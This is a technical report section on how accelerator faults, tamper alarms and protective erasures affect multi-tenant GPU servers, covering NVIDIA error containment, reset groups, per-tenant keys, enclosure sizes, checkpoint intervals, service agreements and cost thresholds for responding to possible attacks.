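On NVIDIA's older Volta GPUs, an uncorrectable memory error affected every program on the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Error Containment*, its data-centre GPUs from the A100 (Ampere) generation onward normally limit the damage to the programs that encounter the error. NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* explains that the driver then ends the affected program and takes the faulty page of memory out of use, which is called page offlining. Other programs continue, and new ones can start in the remaining memory. At the next reset, the GPU replaces the faulty row and the page becomes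 usable again.

The available features depend on the GPU model. In its June guide, NVIDIA (2023) listed row replacement for all four chip families it covered, but containment and page offlining only for the large data-centre chips in the A100 and H100. The A6000 belongs to a family without containment, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that each uncorrectable error they caused stopped every program on the card.

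NVIDIA's driver reports faults with numbered codes called Xids, and NVIDIA's management program, nvidia-smi, recommends a recovery action. Together they give this range of outcomes:

| Fault | What stops | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault in one program (Xid 43) | That program | Restarting the program |
| Contained memory error (Xid 94) | The program that met it | Restarting the program, and resetting the GPU when convenient |
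| Uncontained memory error (Xid 95) | Several programs, possibly all | Resetting the GPU before the affected programs restart |
| NVLink error (Xid 74) | Work that needs the failed link | Resetting the GPU or rebooting the server |
| Fatal error in the driver's shared-memory software | Possibly everything on the server | Rebooting the operating system |

A field study found that error containment on NVIDIA GPUs often falls short, although NVIDIA describes uncontained errors as rare. An early version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), reported that the recovery features reduced the effect of uncorrectable errors on Ampere users' programs 70.6 percent of the time. One uncontained error persisted for 17 days during testing because no monitoring system triggered a reset. Containment therefore needs a monitor that widens the response when a narrow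 one fails.

A narrow response can also postpone the repair. After a contained error, nvidia-smi lists draining the GPU as the recommended action, which means starting no new jobs and letting existing ones finish or reach a checkpoint before the reset. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* describes an H100 error that took 19 hours to recover from, including the time to drain the server.

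### What partitioning a GPU separates

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory controllers, cache banks and connections between the processors and memory. A program that fails in one partition should not disturb programs in the others. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, by contrast, lets programs share a GPU without fixed partitions, and a fault in one program can end all of them.

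Job schedulers can use the same divisions. Kubernetes' *GPU health checking* shows a fault recorded against a single MIG partition, so an operator could stop sending work to that partition and keep using the rest of the GPU.

A hardware reset affects every partition on the GPU. If a memory error affects one partition, the others can keep running, but the operator has to drain them before resetting the GPU for a full repair. The reset also wipes the whole memory, so it can't be used to erase only one tenant's data. The driver routinely wipes just the memory that has been freed, but a failed or hostile host can stop it.

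NVIDIA's documents are also inconsistent about whether MIG can keep tenants' data secret from the operator. A product page states that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs isolate each partition with confidential computing, but the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) describe only modes that assign one or more whole GPUs to a protected virtual machine. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that the newer white paper no longer listed support for several confidential tenants per GPU, and nobody replied with a working set-up. Forum posts are weak evidence, but an operator should ask for a demonstration before promising tenants this protection.

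### Which accelerators have to be reset together

A reset group is the set of devices or partitions that the operator must restart together. In the server from the opening example, a hospital uses four GPUs, a software company uses three, and a student uses one. Whether resetting the student's GPU interrupts the hospital depends on the hardware generation and on Fabric Manager, the program that sets up and monitors the switches connecting the GPUs.

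| NVIDIA GPUs joined by NVLink | Reset group |
|---|---|
| Older than Ampere | All GPUs linked to the one being reset |
| Ampere, linked directly without switches | One GPU |
| Ampere with switches, Fabric Manager running | One GPU |
| Ampere with switches, Fabric Manager not running | All linked GPUs |
| Hopper and later, with switches | One GPU, whether or not Fabric Manager is running |

The last row follows the text of the nvidia-smi manual, although a table in the same manual still groups the newer GPUs with Ampere. An operator should test this on its own servers.

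A GPU can be reset only when no program is using it. NVIDIA does not guarantee that the reset will work, and its manual advises against using the command in production. If the GPU is unhealthy afterwards, the operator has to switch the whole server off and on. An emergency plan that relies on a single-GPU reset therefore needs a fallback, which in the example would interrupt all three tenants.

AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* tells operators not to assume that resetting one GPU in a hive, its term for a group of linked accelerators, leaves the others undisturbed. Using a software setting to hide a GPU from a program does not help, because the GPU stays in the same reset group. AMD recommends running one workload per hive where possible, and says that assigning a complete reset group to one virtual machine gives the strongest isolation commonly available. Even then, operators should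 test whether a reset that one tenant starts can affect the host or other tenants.

For rack-sized systems, NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence* distinguishes restarting a GPU, a compute tray (one removable server) and a whole rack. After each kind of restart, the operator has to check that all the links work again. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes NVLink partitions, which put a hardware boundary around a subset of GPUs. But the default partition lets all the GPUs communicate, so an administrator has to create the boundaries before different tenants start using the system.

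Confidential computing can also cause a break-in to affect more of the system. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. If one tenant rents the whole rack, erasing all of it harms nobody else. If several tenants share it, the operator needs to know which keys they have in common.

### A separate key for each tenant

Separate keys allow an operator to erase one tenant's data without touching anyone else's. TDX already gives each virtual machine its own memory key. An accelerator with encrypted HBM could do the same for each partition, in these steps:

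1. The operator creates a partition and reserves a free key slot for it. Slots are limited. The example machine in the Linux kernel documentation has 48 for TDX, and Linux sets one aside for the TDX module, which leaves 47 for tenants.
2. The chip generates a random key and loads it into the memory controllers that serve the partition.
3. The tenant checks a signed report on the chip's firmware and settings, and only then sends its data or the key to its stored files.
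4. While the job runs, the controllers encrypt everything they write to the partition's HBM and decrypt what they read.
5. If an alarm concerns only this tenant, the chip halts the partition and overwrites its key. The contents of that part of the HBM are now unreadable.
6. The chip clears the partition's registers, caches and local memory, which still hold plaintext. TDX enforces a similar order in normal shutdowns. It refuses to free a key slot until the virtual machine has left every processor core and the caches have finished writing their contents back to memory.
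7. The chip overwrites the partition's HBM. This is no longer urgent, but old data would fail an integrity check under a new key.
8. The slot becomes free, and the next tenant gets a new key.

In an ordinary shutdown, the tenant saves its work before step 5.

NVIDIA's large accelerators do not appear to support this yet, because their HBM is apparently unencrypted. The August 2025 release notes describe encryption between the GPU and its memory chips on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card with external memory, but mention nothing similar for the Hopper or B200 GPUs. The nvidia-smi manual lists memory encryption as a single setting for the whole GPU, which takes effect after a reboot, and does not mention a key for each partition.

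The practical substitute is to give each tenant a whole GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode allows several protected virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU, so erasing one GPU's keys and memory affects only one tenant.

Even a complete system of per-tenant keys would leave several things unprotected:

- Data in use. The circuits that do the calculations need plaintext, so an intruder who can probe them doesn't need the key.
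- Traffic between GPUs. In the Hopper mode that assigns eight GPUs to one virtual machine, data crosses NVLink unencrypted.
- Copies elsewhere. Erasing a partition's key does nothing to the tenant's checkpoints or to weights in the host's memory.
- The firmware that manages the keys. An attacker who controls it could expose every tenant's key.
- Availability. A tenant can still lose work when the shared power supply fails or somebody resets the GPU.

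Replacing a key that an attacker may have copied can be disruptive too. In the eight-GPU mode, the tenant can get new encryption keys only by shutting down its virtual machine and starting it again.

### When the package itself is open

A failed integrity check in one tenant's memory is no reason to erase other tenants' keys, but a hole in the accelerator's package is. The chip's own circuits enforce the boundaries between partitions, and a probe on the memory bypasses them. The intruder can then read every tenant's weights and prompts, whichever tenant they were targeting.

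Enclosure sensors provide the evidence that justifies erasing the whole device, but they can also give false alarms. Suppose a mesh track cracks on a GPU with seven tenants. If the GPU erases everything, all seven lose unsaved work although nobody attacked. If it erases only one partition, the other six keep their work, but they would be exposed if the attack were real. Better partitioning cannot remove this conflict, because only erasing everything protects all the tenants once the package may be open.

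Treating every tenant's fault as local would be the opposite mistake, because memory errors like those in *GPUThor* may precede a takeover of the host. After ending the suspected tenant's session, the operator can stop accepting new tenants on that GPU, and widen the response if the host or the firmware also shows signs of tampering. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* already combines evidence in a similar way for ordinary faults. It tells users to compare the whole set of error codes with a list of rules, because one code alone may not identify the problem.

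The table below applies one principle: the response should cover every secret that the evidence puts at risk, and no others.

| Evidence | Narrowest defensible response | Who loses work |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault in one program | End the program | One tenant |
| Failed integrity check or contained memory error | End that tenant's session and take the faulty memory out of use | One tenant |
| Theft of one tenant's key | Erase and replace that key | One tenant |
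| Memory errors that follow one tenant between GPUs | End the session, bar the tenant and inspect the host | One tenant |
| Uncontained memory error | Reset the GPU, but keep stored keys | Every tenant on the GPU |
| Firmware that fails its signature or attestation check | Erase the accelerator's keys and memory, and withhold it until staff have checked it | Every tenant on the accelerator |
| Takeover of the host | End all sessions on the server and replace every key the host could reach | Every tenant on the server |
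| Broken mesh around one accelerator | Erase all keys and memory on that accelerator | Every tenant on the accelerator |
| Broken mesh around a tray or rack | Erase everything inside, unless inner barriers still protect the accelerators | Every tenant in the enclosure |
| High temperature across a rack, with no other sign of attack | Pause the rack | Every tenant in the rack, but only for a time |

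A hostile tenant may be able to cause an uncontained memory error and so interrupt everyone else on the GPU. The GPU then has to be reset, but tenants can resume from checkpoints afterwards as long as the response leaves their stored keys intact.

### An enclosure for a chip, a tray or a rack

The size of the enclosure determines how many accelerators a broken mesh affects. *Technical Options* considers boundaries from a single chip to an entire data centre. A chip-sized enclosure can be installed early in the supply chain, and getting past it would probably take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires microscopic circuits. Larger enclosures are faster to develop because they can fit standard trays and racks. But an intruder who defeats one reaches every accelerator inside, and a larger surface has more room for flaws.

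The table compares the three sizes for 72,000 accelerators in NVL72 racks, which have four GPUs per tray. It assumes one false alarm per enclosure every hundred years and a 5 percent chance per year that each accelerator needs repair.

| | Chip | Tray | Rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators erased per trigger | 1 | 4 | 72 |
| False alarms a year in the fleet | 720 | 180 | 10 |
| Accelerators erased a year by false alarms | 720 | 720 | 720 |
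| Chance that an enclosure needs opening for repair within a year | 5 percent | 19 percent | 98 percent |
| Links that need encryption | All links leaving the chip's package | Links between trays and beyond | Links leaving the rack |

On these assumptions, false alarms erase the same number of accelerators whatever the size of the enclosure. A tenant renting one accelerator has a 1 percent chance of an erasure each year in all three cases. A job that needs all 72 accelerators would be interrupted about once in a hundred years with a rack enclosure, but would lose an accelerator about every 17 months with 72 chip enclosures.

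That advantage would probably shrink in practice, because a rack enclosure has more wall area and hoses and gets more visits from technicians, all of which can cause false alarms. A saboteur could also do more damage with the same effort, since drilling one hole would erase 72 accelerators.

Repair is the greatest difficulty for a sealed rack. Spare accelerators inside it would help, but at a 5 percent yearly failure rate, an average of 16 of the 72 accelerators would fail within five years. Spares are easier to use in a rack like the NVL72, where central switches connect every GPU, than in the grids that join Google's TPUs, where one failed chip complicates the routes between the others.

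Smaller enclosures need more encryption because more links cross their boundaries. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic over PCIe, which connects the GPU to the host and the wider network, would take about 0.5 percent. If the enclosure covered only the processor die, traffic to the HBM would also need encryption, and encrypting it would take about 11 percent. These are rough estimates, and dedicated circuits might reduce the overhead.

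*Technical Options* also recommends combining a chip enclosure with a larger one, which would make it harder to bring tools near the chip. Two layers would also allow a narrower response, in which a break in the rack's wall could pause the jobs and summon staff, while each accelerator would erase itself only if its own enclosure was breached. If a technician forgot to switch off the rack's alarm, the tenants would lose some time but no data. This works only if the inner enclosure can hold off an intruder until its accelerator has finished erasing. Until chip-sized enclosures can cope with an accelerator's heat, enclosing a tray assigned to a single tenant is a reasonable compromise, since a false alarm there would erase four accelerators and interrupt only that tenant.

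## What a response costs the jobs that are running

The harm an erasure does depends on the job the accelerator was running. A training run on thousands of accelerators stops on all of them but can usually resume from a recent checkpoint. An inference service, which answers users' requests with a finished model, loses the requests the affected machines were handling. A small tenant who saved nothing has to start again.

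### A training run stops everywhere

Large training runs usually proceed in steps, and all the accelerators exchange results before any begins the next step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a single GPU failure could force Meta's whole job to restart. Of the 466 interruptions mentioned earlier, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about 7.8 unexpected stops a day. Automated tools handled nearly all of them, and the job still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

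An erasure would affect a running job much as one of those 419 failures did, provided the tenant still had a checkpoint and the key to decrypt it. Failure records from large clusters are therefore a reasonable guide to how much an erasure would disrupt the jobs.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training job run on 480 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in late 2025. The job ended abnormally 23 times, about once every 56 hours of training, and lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each time. The median downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where software restarted the job, and 3.3 hours in the 17 cases where staff did, partly because some failures came at night or on weekends. Loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average.

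At those rates, erasing one GPU would delay the job by about 2.9 hours, even if it restarted automatically. All 480 GPUs lose that time, so the total is about 1,400 GPU-hours, or nearly two months of work for a single GPU.

Meta has since made its large jobs more reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that achieved 95 to 97 percent effective training time. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, most often because of faulty HBM. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is one interruption per GPU every nine and a half years. A tamper sensor with one false alarm per GPU every ten years would roughly double the number of interruptions.

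### How often a job should save its work

A job that saves too often wastes time saving, and one that saves too rarely loses more work at each failure. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the standard compromise, which dates from 1974. It uses four times:

- *T*<sub>s</sub>, how long each save holds up the job
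- *T*<sub>c</sub>, the interval between checkpoints
- *T*<sub>f</sub>, the mean time between failures
- *T*<sub>r</sub>, the time needed to restart

Between two failures the job saves *T*<sub>f</sub>/*T*<sub>c</sub> times, and the failure then destroys half an interval of work on average. The time lost per failure is

(*T*<sub>f</sub>/*T*<sub>c</sub>) *T*<sub>s</sub> + *T*<sub>c</sub>/2 + *T*<sub>r</sub>.

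A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when

*T*<sub>c</sub> = √(2 *T*<sub>s</sub> *T*<sub>f</sub>),

and the share of time lost is then

√(2 *T*<sub>s</sub>/*T*<sub>f</sub>) + *T*<sub>r</sub>/*T*<sub>f</sub>.

The approximation works when saving and restarting take much less time than the job usually runs between failures. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes that the mean time between failures for a job on *N* identical devices is that of a single device divided by *N*.

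The Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly every 186 minutes on average, and this example assumes that each save held it up for one minute. One false alarm per device every ten years would add about 4.5 stops a day (16,384 × 0.1 ÷ 365). The last row assumes that a restart takes ten minutes.

| | No false alarms | One per device in 100 years | One per device in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a day | 7.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
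| Best interval between checkpoints | 19 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 10.4 percent | 10.7 percent | 13.0 percent |
| Further time lost to restarts | 5.4 percent | 5.7 percent | 8.5 percent |

Meta lost less than 10 percent in total, so its real saves must have held up the job for less than a minute. Lablup's saves took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds. Faster saves reduce the loss in the third row but not the loss in the fourth, which grows in proportion to the number of stops.

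Lablup also shows that operators don't always follow the formula. The job saved its progress every 134 minutes for most of the run, although the best interval was 45 minutes, and repeated work made up most of its losses.

The formula is for failures that come at random, but an attacker can choose when to force a trigger. Forcing one just before a save destroys a whole interval of work, instead of half on average. Saves can be easy to notice. GPU activity dipped at each one on Lablup's cluster, and Meta found that tens of thousands of GPUs pausing together could change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. If an attacker timed every stop this way, the best interval between saves would be √(*T*<sub>s</sub> *T*<sub>f</sub>), about 30 percent shorter, and jobs would lose 41 percent more time to saving and repeating work. Saving at irregular intervals would make the timing harder to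 guess.

### Restarting only part of the run

At 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything after each failure becomes impractical. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to ten minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. If each device also had one false alarm every ten years, the time between interruptions would fall to about 13 minutes, leaving 25 percent of the time for training.

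Preparation takes up much of the restart time. Finding a replacement GPU can take five minutes, unless the operator keeps some on standby. Setting up the connections takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step can then take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one.

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this delay by dividing the run into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. Recovery works as follows:

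1. The other replicas notice the failure when an exchange of results takes longer than 60 seconds.
2. The replica with the failed GPU goes offline, and the others continue without it.
3. The system replaces the GPU and restarts that replica.
4. The restarted replica copies the current state of the model from the healthy ones while they work on the next step.
5. At the end of that step it contributes zeros to the exchange and receives everyone else's results, which brings it level with the others.

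This reduced the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80 percent. The researchers measured recovery in one experiment with 98,000 GPUs and extrapolated the effect on the model's quality from tests with 256 GPUs.

The method would suit tamper responses well, with some changes. An erased accelerator could signal to the rest of its job that it is leaving, which would avoid the 60-second wait. The copying in step 4 needs more protection because it sends the model through CPU memory and over the ordinary network. Healthy machines should check that the recipient runs genuine firmware before sending anything, and should encrypt the transfer. Otherwise, an intruder could pose as a recovering replica and receive the weights.

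A saboteur could still stop the whole run by triggering the response on one accelerator in each replica, 10 to 20 in all. The job would then have to restart from its last stored checkpoint. Meta writes one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

### An inference service loses requests and cached context

A language model processes the user's prompt and then generates its answer piece by piece. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new piece, it keeps intermediate results, called the key-value cache, in HBM. An erasure destroys both this cache and the model's weights. It also affects neighbouring GPUs, because a large model usually runs across several, and *LUMEN* (2026) notes that the failure of any one of them disables the whole group.

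A conversation may survive the loss of the accelerator running it. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Huawei's cloud that keeps the prompt and the answer so far in the host's memory. Another accelerator processes both as one long prompt to rebuild the cache, then continues the answer, so the user notices only a pause. With the DeepSeek V3 model on 80 accelerators, recovery took 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for restarting the whole service. Without a stored copy of the compiled program, compiling alone could take up to 15 minutes.

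DeepSeek V3 consists largely of separate "experts", and only a few of them process each piece of text. Li and colleagues found that the model could lose one in 32 experts with little effect on accuracy. A service could therefore keep running for a while without the weights held on an erased accelerator.

This kind of recovery depends on the host's memory. If an intruder has broken into the server, the response may have to destroy the host's memory key too, and users would then have to resend their requests.

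Rebuilding the cache is slow for long conversations, so researchers have tried backing it up. *GhostServe* (2026) warns that plain copying to host memory or disk can delay the processing of prompts, and that the copies compete with other requests for memory. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) proposes copying the cache to other machines in the background, so that interrupted answers can continue almost at once. *FailSafe* (2025), tested on a server with eight H100s, also uses backups and reports recovery delays about a hundred times shorter than with standard methods. Because the cache contains a processed form of the user's conversation, each backup needs encryption and its own means of erasure. Otherwise, an intruder could read the conversation from a backup on a neighboring machine even if the copy on the accelerator is protected.

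For the operator, lost capacity may matter more than lost requests. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) argues this and describes a way to recover faster by leaving data in GPU memory when only the serving software has crashed. This doesn't work after an erasure, so the service needs spare machines. Suppose ten groups of GPUs share the work equally and run at 85 percent of capacity. If one group fails, the other nine can take over its work by running at 94 percent. If all ten groups had been running at 95 percent, the remaining nine would need to run at 106 percent, so users would have to queue.

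### A small job can lose everything

Most jobs are much smaller. *Story of Two GPUs*, the published version of *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that 74 percent of jobs on a University of Illinois supercomputer used a single GPU. These jobs averaged two and a quarter hours, though 1 percent ran for nearly two days or longer.

An erasure at a random time is more likely to hit a long job than a short one. If a GPU runs 99 two-hour jobs and one 48-hour job, the long job takes up about 20 percent of the time, so it has about a 20 percent chance of being interrupted.

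The checkpoint formula helps explain why the owner of a small job may have saved nothing. For one GPU that fails every ten years and takes a minute to save, the best interval between checkpoints is 54 hours, so a two-day job gains nothing on average from saving. At one false alarm per century, the chance of one hitting a particular two-day job is about 1 in 18,000. But a tenant whose job is hit loses a day's work on average, and up to two days if the alarm comes near the end. A student with a deadline would have good reason to save more often than every 54 hours, and an operator could make regular checkpoints the default for small jobs.

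The calculation changes when a malicious neighbour causes the errors. Lin and colleagues forced about one uncorrectable memory error an hour on an A6000. If errors arrived at random at that rate, a ten-hour job without checkpoints would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing without interruption. If the job saved a checkpoint every 11 minutes and each save took one minute, it could make progress, but saving and repeating lost work would take up about 18 percent of the time. Each error would also require a reset.

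### What the operator pays for a reset, a lost key or a destroyed chip

The operator also loses the use of the hardware. *Story of Two GPUs* reports that returning a server to service took an average of 0.88 hours for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s, including the wait for other jobs to finish.

Large jobs need spare machines to cover such gaps. The researchers simulated a month-long job that needed 608 H100s. The operator needed 5 percent more GPUs when recovery took 2.2 hours, and 2 percent more when it took five minutes. Using Amazon's rental prices, the researchers estimated that 5 percent extra would cost over $1 million a month for a cluster of 1,000 servers. That is at least $20,000 a month for each spare server, or about $27 an hour.

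The table uses this price to make a rough comparison of the responses for the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators with 1,000 false alarms a year. It assumes that each alarm puts one server out of service. The one-day inspection, the 30-day wait for a new chip and the $30,000 chip price are illustrative, since large buyers negotiate their own terms.

| Response | Time out of service | Servers out of service on average | Cost to the operator per year |
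|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2.2 hours | 0.25 | $60,000 in idle servers |
| Key erased, then restored after an inspection | 1 day | 2.7 | $650,000 in idle servers |
| Chip destroyed | 30 days | 82 | $30 million for chips and $19 million in idle servers |

Destroying the chip costs about 800 times as much as resetting it, and would still cost nearly 500 times as much even if the chip's price were $10,000. The table leaves out the tenants' losses. If nobody has a copy of an erased key, the hardware can return to service just as quickly, but the files encrypted with that key are lost, and they may be worth far more than the chip.

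Replacement may be slowest for the newest hardware. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on recently introduced accelerators, reports that diagnosing and repairing a machine often took several days.

Spares also have to be free when a job needs them, and Lablup's were often busy with other work. Its cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run with four for 60. Either number is enough to replace a single erased server, but if a cooling fault erased five at once, the job would stop until somebody repaired at least one.

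A repaired machine can stay idle because it lacks a valid licence. On Lablup's cluster, nobody renewed the GPU software licences after a hardware replacement, so the repaired machines could not rejoin. The job needed all 60 servers, so its automatic restarts failed for hours. The operators fixed this by switching to licences that could move between machines. Under Petrie's off-switch, a replacement chip would likewise be useless until its first licences arrived.

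### Saving work just before an erasure

An accelerator could save its tenant's work before erasing it, so that the tenant would lose almost nothing after a false alarm. This is possible only if the threat is moving slowly enough to leave time for saving.

An attacker drilling through the casing leaves almost no time to save the running jobs. Overwriting an H100's memory takes at least 24 milliseconds. In that time, the encrypted connection that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200 could carry little more than 240 megabytes, or 0.3 percent of the H100's memory. A small model might fit, but Lablup's large training job needed at least 18 seconds for each save.

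If the threat is a stolen administrator account or a licence about to run out, a minute's delay is usually acceptable, and that is long enough for a save like Lablup's. But saving sends out the accelerator's most valuable contents just when somebody may be attacking it. An intruder who controls the host could set off the alarm to collect the saved data, or slow the storage so that the save never finishes and the erasure never starts. The intruder may also have altered the model already, in which case the tenant would save and later load a corrupted copy.

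An emergency save therefore needs a fixed deadline that the host cannot extend. The data must be encrypted before it leaves the accelerator, and the decryption key must not be on the server.

Continuous encrypted checkpoints meet these conditions with less risk, because the work is already elsewhere when the alarm sounds. One way to do it is this:

1. The tenant gives the accelerator a public key and keeps the matching private key somewhere else.
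2. For each checkpoint, the accelerator generates a new random key and encrypts the saved state with it.
3. It encrypts that random key with the tenant's public key, signs the result and sends everything to remote storage.
4. It then erases its own copy of the random key.

The accelerator can erase itself immediately after an alarm, and the tenant loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. The stored checkpoints are encrypted with a random key, so an intruder who steals them can't read them. To resume the job, the tenant releases the key to a replacement accelerator that has passed its checks.

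Encryption need not slow checkpointing much. Each of Lablup's servers wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint. If eight GPUs split the data equally, that would take about a quarter of a second at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured. The bottleneck was the storage system, where requests spent 93 percent of their time in a queue.

The tenant should keep several checkpoints. Saxena and colleagues recommend this for faults that go unnoticed for longer than the interval between saves, and an intruder can go unnoticed for much longer than a hardware fault. After a real attack, the tenant may need to go back to a checkpoint from several days earlier to be safe, and would then lose much more work than after a false alarm.

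### Advance notice and moving jobs

*TrainMover* (2024) distinguishes planned interruptions, such as maintenance, from failures that stop a job without warning. A response to a slow threat can be a planned interruption. If the operator gives notice, a training job can save its state and prepare a replacement machine before stopping. An inference service can send new requests elsewhere and let the current ones finish.

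A short warning lets a job save its work, but the job still loses time. One minute is enough for a save like Lablup's, but loading that job on other machines takes about half an hour and requires that enough machines be free. The operator can shorten the delay by keeping a few spare machines ready, as Meta does.

Advance notice also helps an attacker who receives it. A thief using a stolen tenant account could use the time to copy data, and an owner suspected of breaking a treaty could move the forbidden work to other chips. An operator can reasonably cut off a suspected tenant immediately and still warn the innocent tenants on the same server. When the owner is the suspect, an outside authority cannot easily warn the tenants without the owner finding out.

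### What service agreements compensate

Cloud agreements typically promise a level of availability. If the provider falls short, the customer receives a credit against the bill, usually a percentage of the charge for the affected service. The credit is based on how long the machine was unavailable and doesn't account for how much work was lost.

An agreement that promises 99.5 percent availability allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If an erased H100 server returns in 2.2 hours, its tenants would get no credit under that agreement. Neither would the owner of a training job that loses 2.9 hours on 60 servers, which is worth about $4,700 at $27 per server-hour. Under a stricter limit, a student who rented one GPU for three days and lost all the work might qualify for a 10 percent credit. If the server has eight GPUs, the rental cost about $245 and the credit would be about $24.

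A tenant should therefore ask before signing whether a protective erasure counts as downtime, and whether it matters if another customer triggered it. Agreements often exclude events outside the provider's control, and a provider might argue that an attack is one of them. That argument is weaker for a false alarm, since the provider chose the sensors and their thresholds. A fairer agreement would refund the computing time between the last checkpoint and the restart, up to a limit based on how often a careful tenant would save checkpoints. The provider would then pay part of the cost of its false alarms and have a reason to reduce them.

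## Deciding when to respond, and how strongly

An operator can lose anything from a few minutes of computing to a whole rack by responding mistakenly, and can lose a model that was very expensive to train by missing an attack. Comparing these losses gives the minimum probability of attack that justifies a response. This comparison works well for accidents, but an attacker who can choose when the alarm sounds can exploit the comparison to harm the operator.

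### The basic threshold

The rule needs three quantities:

- *p*, the probability that an alarm comes from a real attack
- *C*, the cost of responding when there is no attack, including lost work, idle machines and replaced hardware
- *L*, the loss that the response averts in a real attack, minus whatever the response itself costs in that attack

On average, responding saves *pL* and wastes (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

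*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the formula above.

Suppose a rack holds a model whose theft would cost its owner $100 million. If a mistaken erasure costs $10,000, erasure is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds 0.01 percent. If the only response is to destroy the rack, which costs $3 million, the threshold is about 3 percent.

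Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula assumes the outcomes don't depend on the probability. In a data centre they often do, because thieves prefer the servers with the most valuable models. An operator should therefore calculate each server's threshold from what it holds, rather than use an average for the fleet.

### Comparing each response with the next milder one

The 3 percent figure is misleading if the rack can also erase itself. If erasure already prevents 99 percent of the loss, destruction protects only the remaining $1 million, and its threshold rises to 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. The table also includes a pause, which might prevent a fifth of the loss by stopping an intruder who works through software. All the figures are illustrative.

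| Response | Cost if mistaken | Loss averted | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the next milder response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $1,000 | $20 million | 0.005 percent | 0.005 percent |
| Recoverable erasure | $10,000 | $99 million | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Destruction | $3 million | $100 million | 3 percent | 75 percent |

The 75 percent threshold favors destruction because it assumes that the operator would scrap the rack after a real break-in anyway, so destroying it costs nothing extra. If the operator could clean and reuse the rack, destroying it would cost $3 million to save $1 million, which wouldn't be worthwhile even if the break-in were certain.

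The last column is the one to use. In the earlier example of a fleet with one false alarm per device per century, about one alarm in 10,000 was real, which is just enough to justify erasure. An unexplained opening of the server room door raised the chance that an alarm was real to one in 11, or 9 percent. That is still far too low to justify destruction over erasure, though a designer who compared destruction with doing nothing would now destroy the rack.

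Sometimes it is better to gather more evidence before responding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and test first in between. For an accelerator, the test might be a second sensor reading or a visit from a guard, and it is useful only if it finishes before the attack succeeds. There is rarely time to test before erasing secrets when a drill breaks the mesh, but once they are erased, there is plenty of time to test before doing anything permanent.

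### When attackers choose the triggers

The rule treats an alarm as either a real attack or a mistake. It doesn't cover a forced trigger, which is a real attack meant to set off the response. Responding then prevents no harm and causes the damage the attacker wanted. The probability in the formula should therefore be the probability that someone is trying to get what the response protects, and an alarm set off by a saboteur should count as a false alarm even when the sensor has correctly detected an attack.

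Even with that correction, the operator is vulnerable to deliberate false alarms. Suppose a saboteur causes one an hour in that same fleet of 100,000 accelerators. Alarms rise from 1,000 a year to about 9,760, and the share caused by thieves falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 98,000. If the operator keeps erasing, the saboteur's alarms cost about $88 million a year at $10,000 each, but if the operator follows the formula and stops erasing, the next thief gets the model. *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, makes the same point about burglar alarms, which an attacker can defeat just by persuading the guards that the alarm has become unreliable.

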